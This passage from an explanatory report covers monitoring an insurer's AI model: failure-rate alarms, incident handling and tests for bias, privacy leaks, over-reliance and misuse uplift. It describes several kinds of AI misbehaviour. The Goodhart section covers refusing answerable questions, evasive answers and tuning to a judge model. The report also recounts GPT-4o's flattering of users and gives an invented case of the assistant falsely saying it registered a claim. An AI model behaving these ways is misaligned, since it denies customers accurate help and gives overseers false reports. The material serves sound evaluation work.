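where m is the expected number. (This is the Poisson distribution.) With m = 2.4, the chances of 0 to 5 failures add up to 96 per cent, so an alarm at six or more would sound falsely about 4 per cent of the time. If the rate triples to 0.9 per cent, m becomes 7.2, and the chance of at least six failures is about 72 per cent.

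A rate of 0.9 per cent is below the insurer's tolerance of 1 per cent, so the alarm can give the engineers some warning before the assistant exceeds it. With 13 separate four-week counts a year, they should expect a false alarm about once every two years. They would detect a large change sooner if they recalculated the four-week count every Monday, but in an average year about two of the 52 counts would reach six by chance.

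The 4 per cent false-alarm rate also depends on the starting failure rate, which the insurer knows only roughly. Three failures in 1,000 answers are compatible with a true rate of 0.5 per cent. If that had been the rate all along, the alarm would sound in 21 per cent of four-week periods without any change in the assistant.

| Answers graded per week | Weekly cost | Alarm at | False alarms | Chance of detecting a doubling | Chance of detecting a tripling |
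|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $400 | 4 failures | 3% | 22% | 48% |
| 200 | $800 | 6 failures | 4% | 35% | 72% |
| 400 | $1,600 | 10 failures | 3% | 49% | 91% |
| 800 | $3,200 | 16 failures | 4% | 80% | over 99% |

Sampling 400 answers a week instead of 200 would cost about $42,000 more a year. With separate four-week counts, the larger sample would reveal a tripling of the failure rate about eight days sooner on average, sparing about 16 customers a seriously wrong answer. At $400 per customer, that means saving roughly $6,000 each time, so the larger sample would pay for itself only if the rate tripled about seven times a year.

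Sampling risky topics more heavily is a better use of the money. Suppose the serious failure rate for coverage questions triples from 2 to 6 per cent and nothing else changes. Coverage questions are 5 per cent of traffic, so the overall rate rises to about 0.5 per cent, and the general alarm has only a 21 per cent chance of sounding. For another $200 a week, the handlers could grade 50 more coverage answers. With a separate alarm set at nine failures in four weeks, they would detect the change about 85 per cent of the time and get false alarms about 2 per cent of the time.

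### When the rate becomes a target

Once managers reward a low failure rate, engineers will find ways to lower it that don't help customers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people use it for control. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that the law was a major obstacle to monitoring. The insurer can detect three likely distortions by reporting a companion metric for each.

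| How the rate falls | Invented example | Companion metric |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant refuses more | It declines 25% of the questions its documents answer, up from 10% | Share of answerable questions declined |
| It answers vaguely | "Your policy may cover some water damage, subject to its terms." | Share of answers that give the figure or decision the customer asked for |
| Engineers tune it to the judge model | The judge's failure rate falls from 8% to 5%, while the handlers' rate stays at 4% | Difference between the judge's and the handlers' rates on the same new answers |

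Very small models probably get their low hallucination rates on the 2026 AA-Omniscience leaderboard by refusing to answer. FACTS Grounding counts evasive responses as failures to keep vague answers from scoring well.

In the best-documented case of tuning to a grader, the graders were users rather than a judge model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. It thinks the changes in the update together weakened the main signal that had kept such behaviour in check. The ratings probably made things worse, since users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

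Most offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and released the update based on the evaluation and trial results. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. This gives the insurer good reason to have claims handlers read some answers without a grading form and to take their unease seriously.

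### After an alarm

Participants in the NIST workshops complained that organisations often have no plan for when monitoring finds an anomaly. Xie lists possible responses, including an audit, human review, a fallback system and suspension of a feature.

The insurer's handlers first recheck the six failures, in case a handler opened the wrong policy, and then look for a common cause. If four of the six concern the same exclusion, the insurer can send questions about that exclusion to the call centre the same day and keep the assistant running for other questions. If the failures began with a new model or set of instructions, the engineers can restore the old one. The insurer should also search its records for other customers who got the same wrong answer, and correct the answer before they rely on it.

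If there is no obvious cause, the handlers grade 1,000 other answers from the same four weeks and apply the release rule, which allows at most four serious failures. They leave out the original 800 because the high count in that sample prompted the check. An assistant whose true rate was still 0.3 per cent would pass about 82 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent if its rate had risen to 0.9 per cent. If the assistant fails, it stops answering coverage questions until the engineers have fixed it and a new version has passed.

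### From incidents to new failure conditions

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and announced the resulting report, IR 8621, in November. According to NIST's *Workshop on AI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. It lists evidence collection, information sharing, and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work. The insurer therefore can't yet adopt a finished procedure from NIST.

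*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a slide deck for the workshop, lists hallucinations among the malfunctions that can cause an incident. But it says that NIST's planned recommendations will focus particularly on harm to national security and public safety. A wrong answer about flood cover could meet the deck's working definition of an incident and still be outside that focus.

In NIST's workshop programme (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity warns that investigations collapse if nobody was already recording the information needed to reproduce a failure when it happened. For each answer, the insurer should store the question, the retrieved passages, the policy and model versions, and the assistant's instructions. It should also decide in advance who may read these records. Anthropic's privacy controls limited its engineers' access to conversations that users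 hadn't reported, which protected those users but slowed the 2025 investigation.

Repairs can cause new failures. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) lists responses to earlier incidents, data updates and retraining among the points at which AI systems go wrong. In 2025, for example, Anthropic engineers exposed a deeper fault when they removed an old workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. After every repair, the insurer should therefore run its fixed test set along with the question that caused the incident and several rewordings of it.

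Some incidents will also reveal a gap in the failure conditions. Suppose a customer reports a burst pipe, and the assistant replies, "I've registered your claim." The assistant cannot register claims, and the customer misses the deadline for reporting the damage. The answer misstates no limit, clause or law, omits no policy condition and contradicts nothing earlier, so it meets none of the five failure conditions. The insurer adds a sixth, under which an answer fails if it says that the assistant or the insurer has done something that it has not.

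The measured rate may now rise even though the assistant hasn't changed. To keep the figures comparable, the handlers regrade a sample of stored answers under the new condition, and the insurer reports the rate with and without it for a few months. The insurer also has to recalculate the alarm limit. If the sixth condition raises the normal rate from 0.3 to 0.4 per cent, the expected number of failures in four weeks becomes 3.2, and an alarm set at six failures would go off falsely about 11 per cent of the time. Raising the limit to seven would bring that back to about 4 per cent.

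## The same steps for bias, privacy leaks, over-reliance and misuse

The insurer's assistant could get every coverage limit right and still harm people. It could treat customers with certain names more generously, give one customer's phone number to another, or lead a claims handler to trust its answers without checking them. NIST's Generative AI Profile lists all three risks, along with the risk that a model could help someone make a weapon, which barely concerns an insurer. The steps used for hallucination can turn each of these concerns into a failure condition and a metric. But for these risks, evaluators seldom pass or fail a single answer on its own.

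### Bias: changing only the name

Suppose the insurer worries that its assistant treats some ethnic groups worse than others. It writes 500 questions about cover and sends each one twice, changing only the customer's name, because a single answer doesn't show whether another customer would have been told something different. A pair fails if the assistant says the loss is covered in one answer and not in the other.

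In a hypothetical set of results, the assistant says yes to 400 questions with the first set of names (80 per cent) and 380 with the second (76 per cent). The decision changes in 50 pairs, or 10 per cent. Only the first name gets a yes in 35 of those pairs, and only the second does in the other 15.

The 10 per cent figure overstates the bias because the assistant's answers vary even when the name stays the same. If the engineers sent each question twice under the same name, the decision might still change in 8 per cent of pairs. But random changes should favour each name about equally often, and would produce a split at least as uneven as 35 to 15 less than 1 per cent of the time. The 4-point gap is therefore the better measure of bias, while the 10 per cent shows how inconsistent the assistant's decisions are.

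A paired test covers only the markers someone thought to change. It also misses differences in quality of service, such as those between languages or dialects, which NIST includes in its definition of harmful bias. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's voting test, for instance, answers in Spanish were about one and a half times as likely to be faulty as answers in English.

Whether such a gap counts as a harm depends on the baseline. Suppose the insurer's call centre gives seriously wrong answers to 1.5 per cent of English speakers and 4 per cent of Spanish speakers, and the assistant cuts these rates to 0.3 and 1.2 per cent. Spanish speakers are better off than before, and the gap has shrunk from 2.5 points to 0.9. But they are now 4 times as likely as English speakers to get a seriously wrong answer, up from 2.7 times. NIST concedes that people will disagree about the right baseline.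 Its own examples are cases in which someone ends up worse off than with no AI at all, and the assistant's gap would not count as a harm by that standard.

### Two fairness metrics that disagree

For business decisions that rely on a generative system, NIST suggests general fairness metrics, including *demographic parity* and *equalised odds*. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in each group. Equalised odds requires approval rates to match across groups for valid claims and, separately, for invalid ones.

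Suppose the insurer uses a model to approve claims for immediate payment.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 100 | 100 |
| Valid claims | 60 | 30 |
| Valid claims approved | 48 (80%) | 24 (80%) |
| Invalid claims approved | 0 | 0 |
| Overall approval rate | 48% | 24% |

The model satisfies equalised odds perfectly and fails demographic parity by 24 points. No amount of engineering can remove the conflict while the groups differ in their share of valid claims. A group's approval rate is

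b × t + (1 − b) × f

where b is the share of its claims that are valid, t is the share of valid claims approved and f is the share of invalid claims approved. If t and f are the same for both groups but b differs, the approval rates can match only when t equals f. The model would then be as likely to approve an invalid claim as a valid one, which makes it useless.

The choice between the metrics depends on why b differs. If Group Y mostly holds a cheaper policy with more exclusions, demographic parity counts the resulting gap as bias, while equalised odds takes the policy's terms as given. The insurer should decide which view of fairness it intends before calculating either metric.

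### What civil rights groups asked of NIST

In March 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other groups asked NIST to recommend testing for both *disparate treatment* and *disparate impact* wherever AI systems are used in high-stakes areas such as housing, lending and employment. They made the request in *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which responds to the draft NIST AI 800-2. Disparate treatment means different outputs for otherwise identical inputs, as in the test with names, while disparate impact means unequal outcomes, whatever the cause.

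The groups also want evaluators to record whether a benchmark can detect such differences, to report results separately for each group that discrimination law protects, and to keep monitoring after release. They ask NIST to support new benchmarks for these areas, because existing ones weren't designed to detect practices such as steering home buyers towards particular neighbourhoods.

NFHA bases this partly on its own test of language models that recommend houses. Manual audits of the raw data caught hallucinations and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. The letter gives no error rates, so it supports the case for human review but doesn't show how much bias there was. NIST may be slow to act on the requests because the White House has told it to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework.

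### Privacy: planting a secret and trying to extract it

For privacy, the insurer could count an answer as a failure if it reveals a personal detail from records that the customer has no right to see. A grader who finds a phone number in an answer usually can't tell whose it is, so the insurer can add 200 invented customers to its test records, each with a phone number that appears nowhere else. Any answer containing one of those numbers is a leak, and a simple program can find it.

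Testers log in as other customers and send 20 prompts aimed at each of the 200 invented records, or 4,000 in all. Suppose 12 prompts succeed and between them reveal 6 different numbers. The leak rate is then 0.3 per cent of prompts but 3 per cent of records. The second figure matters more to the people in the records. It can only rise as testers make more attempts, so the insurer should report the number of attempts with it.

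A model can also reveal personal data that it memorised in training. A developer can test for this by planting invented details in the training data and trying to extract them. A detail planted a hundred times may be easier to extract than a real address that appears once, so the number of copies matters. NIST warns that a model may memorise details that appear in only a few training samples. The insurer bought its model, so it can't run this test. Outsiders can check only for text they have reason to think was in the training data, and NIST notes that most developers don't disclose their sources.

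The TV Spoilers scenario in NIST's ARIA pilot was a harmless version of the same idea. But its risk score combines leaks with other faults, so nobody can derive a leak rate from it.

Suppose the insurer's testers send 3,000 prompts and find no leak. By the 3/n rule, this suggests a rate below 0.1 per cent, which could still mean up to 10 leaks a month. Even that limit holds only for prompts like the ones in the test. An attacker can keep trying different prompts until one works, then reuse it on every record. One prompt that the testers didn't think of could therefore expose all the insurer's customers, even though the test found no leaks.

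Testing with planted secrets also misses sensitive facts that a model infers. NIST notes that a model can deduce such facts by combining scattered information, and that a wrong deduction can also harm someone. If a customer asks about cover for wigs and then for anti-nausea drugs, the assistant might mention cancer. No record contains that inference, so testers have no string to search for, and people will disagree about whether the assistant leaked anything.

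An organisation that searches the Profile by the tag "Data Privacy" will miss the tests for leaked training data. These tests are under MEASURE 2.10, the subcategory on privacy, but none of its three suggested actions has that tag.

### Over-reliance: how often people accept wrong advice

Over-reliance is excessive trust in a system's output. Suppose the insurer gives its claims handlers an assistant that suggests whether a loss is covered. A decision fails if the handler accepts a wrong suggestion, and the metric is the share of wrong suggestions that handlers accept.

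To measure it, the insurer takes 1,000 past cases whose correct outcome it knows and makes the suggestion wrong in 200 of them. One randomly chosen group of handlers sees the suggestions, and another decides the same cases without them. The results below are invented.

| | Right decisions without advice | Right decisions with advice |
|---|---|---|
| 800 cases with a right suggestion | 720 (90%) | 768 (96%) |
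| 200 cases with a wrong suggestion | 180 (90%) | 130 (65%) |
| All 1,000 cases | 900 (90%) | 898 (90%) |

Handlers accepted 70 of the 200 wrong suggestions, or 35 per cent. The group without advice made the same mistake in 10 per cent of those cases, so the advice accounts for only 25 of the 35 percentage points. Without the second group, the insurer would have attributed all 35 to the assistant.

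The handlers also rejected 32 of the 800 correct suggestions. NIST lists unwarranted aversion to AI as a risk alongside over-reliance. The insurer needs both figures because handlers could reduce their acceptance of wrong advice to 10 per cent by ignoring the assistant altogether.

Each of these rates depends on the people using the assistant as well as on the assistant itself. If it is wrong 2 per cent of the time and handlers accept 35 per cent of its errors, then 0.7 per cent of decisions go wrong through bad advice. If engineers halve the error rate to 1 per cent, but handlers check less because they see fewer mistakes and so accept 70 per cent of the errors, the result is still 0.7 per cent. NIST likewise says that people may come to over-rely on these systems as the technology becomes more reliable.

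In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) suggest that expertise matters too, because beginners may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong response that an expert can discard. Over the eight-week trial, participants with access to language models came to think them less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. This is evidence about trust, but the trial didn't measure how often participants accepted wrong advice.

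The weakness of the insurer's experiment is that handlers who see a wrong suggestion in every fifth case will soon become suspicious. At a realistic error rate of 2 per cent, collecting 200 wrong suggestions would take 10,000 decisions. At ten decisions an hour and $40 an hour, the handlers' time would cost $40,000.

NIST also suggests recording when people override a system's decisions, which takes much less work. But a low override rate could mean that the assistant is nearly always right or that nobody is checking it.

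"Over-reliance" also implies that the person should have known better. A handler with the policy open on the next screen could have caught a wrong limit, but a customer who has only the assistant's answer may have had no practical way to catch it. Blaming the customer would hide the assistant's failure, so the insurer should apply the metric only where the person had the means to check.

### Misuse: what people can do with the system that they couldn't do without it

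For misuse, grading outputs is even less informative. A model might state a dangerous fact that is already easy to find, or give harmless-looking advice that solves someone's main problem. Researchers therefore measure *uplift*, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. The unit is a person attempting a task, and the metric is the success rate of people with the system compared with that of people without it.

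Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind in biology between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks on laboratory tasks that modelled a procedure with potential for misuse. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

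Four people (5.2 per cent) in the group with models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no significant difference, but the interval is wide enough that the models could have cut people's chances of finishing by about three-quarters or more than doubled them.

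The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, each spending eight weeks in a laboratory, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

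The difference was clearer in partial progress, where the group with models had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the low completion rates became apparent, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome. Still, a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

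These results support an argument in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which calls uplift poorly defined and therefore hard to measure. The paper recommends recording success at several points along a task and observing how people use the system, instead of testing for a single yes-or-no result.

The result depends on how the trial defined uplift. The participants were novices, and the same models might help a trained biologist by a different amount. The comparison group had the internet, so the trial measured what the models add to a search engine. The developers' safety classifiers, which are meant to block dangerous requests, were switched off, so the result describes the models rather than the products available to the public. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. An estimate of risk would also need to include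 how many people would attempt this kind of misuse, which uplift doesn't measure.

The trial's finding of no significant difference is also poor grounds for reassurance about current models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations and found that the mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They conclude that future trials could find greater uplift.

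NIST has no settled method yet. Its draft on evaluating uplift, SP 2400-801, is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

### How the four risks compare with hallucination

| Risk | What passes or fails | Reference label | Human subjects | Enough failures to count in ordinary use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | An answer | The policy, the law or the insurer's records | No | Usually |
| Bias | A pair of answers, or a gap between groups | None for pairs, but gaps in accuracy need one | Not for pairs | Often, except in small groups |
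| Privacy leak | A record that testers try to extract | Exact for planted details, none for inferences | No | Seldom |
| Over-reliance | A person's decision | The correct decision | Yes | Yes, if someone checks the decisions |
| Misuse | A person's attempt at a task | A success criterion for a stand-in task | Yes | No |

Hallucination is the easiest of the five risks for the insurer to measure because it has documents to check answers against and 10,000 new answers a month. Paired tests for bias take even less work, since a program can compare two decisions without knowing which is right. But because the tests don't check whether decisions are right, an assistant that wrongly rejects every customer passes.

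The earlier sample sizes can't be reused either. For over-reliance, the insurer learns less from 1,000 decisions by 10 handlers than from 1,000 decisions by 100 handlers, because each person's decisions tend to follow the same habits. The correction for repeated runs of one question also applies to repeated decisions by one handler.

To measure misuse and the worst privacy leaks, the insurer has to provoke failures, as with planted phone numbers, or measure a safer substitute, as in the laboratory trial. It can't wait for real failures and count them. Both methods give a rate under test conditions, and no simple calculation converts that rate into the number of incidents to expect next year.

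### Recording a risk that nobody can measure

MEASURE 1.1 requires an organisation to document any risk it will not or cannot measure. Under MEASURE 3.2, it should also consider ways to track risks that have no metric yet. In action MS-1.1-009, NIST adds that the record should explain why a risk can't be measured. The action applies to all generative AI risks, although its only tag is "Information Integrity".

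An entry such as "Inference of sensitive data: not currently measurable" would satisfy the wording of MEASURE 1.1 and help nobody. The insurer could instead write:

> The assistant may infer an illness from a customer's questions and mention it. We can't calculate a rate, because our graders disagree about what counts as an inference. In October, a privacy officer read 200 conversations and found two doubtful cases. The assistant has no access to medical claims, and we won't give it access until we have a test. The privacy officer will read another 200 conversations in April, or sooner if a customer complains.

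This entry describes the harm, explains why the number is missing, and gives the available evidence. It also names a precaution, a person and a date. The two doubtful cases show that the concern has some basis, but they don't establish a failure rate of 1 per cent, because another reader might have found none or ten.

The record should also distinguish risks that cannot be measured from risks the organization chooses not to measure. The insurer could measure over-reliance among its handlers for $40,000 and may reasonably decide to spend the money elsewhere. A later manager can reconsider that decision when the assistant starts to influence larger claims, but only if the entry gives the price instead of just calling the risk unmeasurable.

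An unmeasured risk also complicates the release decision, because the insurer can't show that the risk is within its tolerance, as MEASURE 2.6 requires. For inferred illnesses, the insurer can restrict the assistant to make the harm less likely, as the entry does, or a named manager can accept the risk in writing. If the release report left the risk out, the insurer would in effect be accepting it without anyone having decided to.
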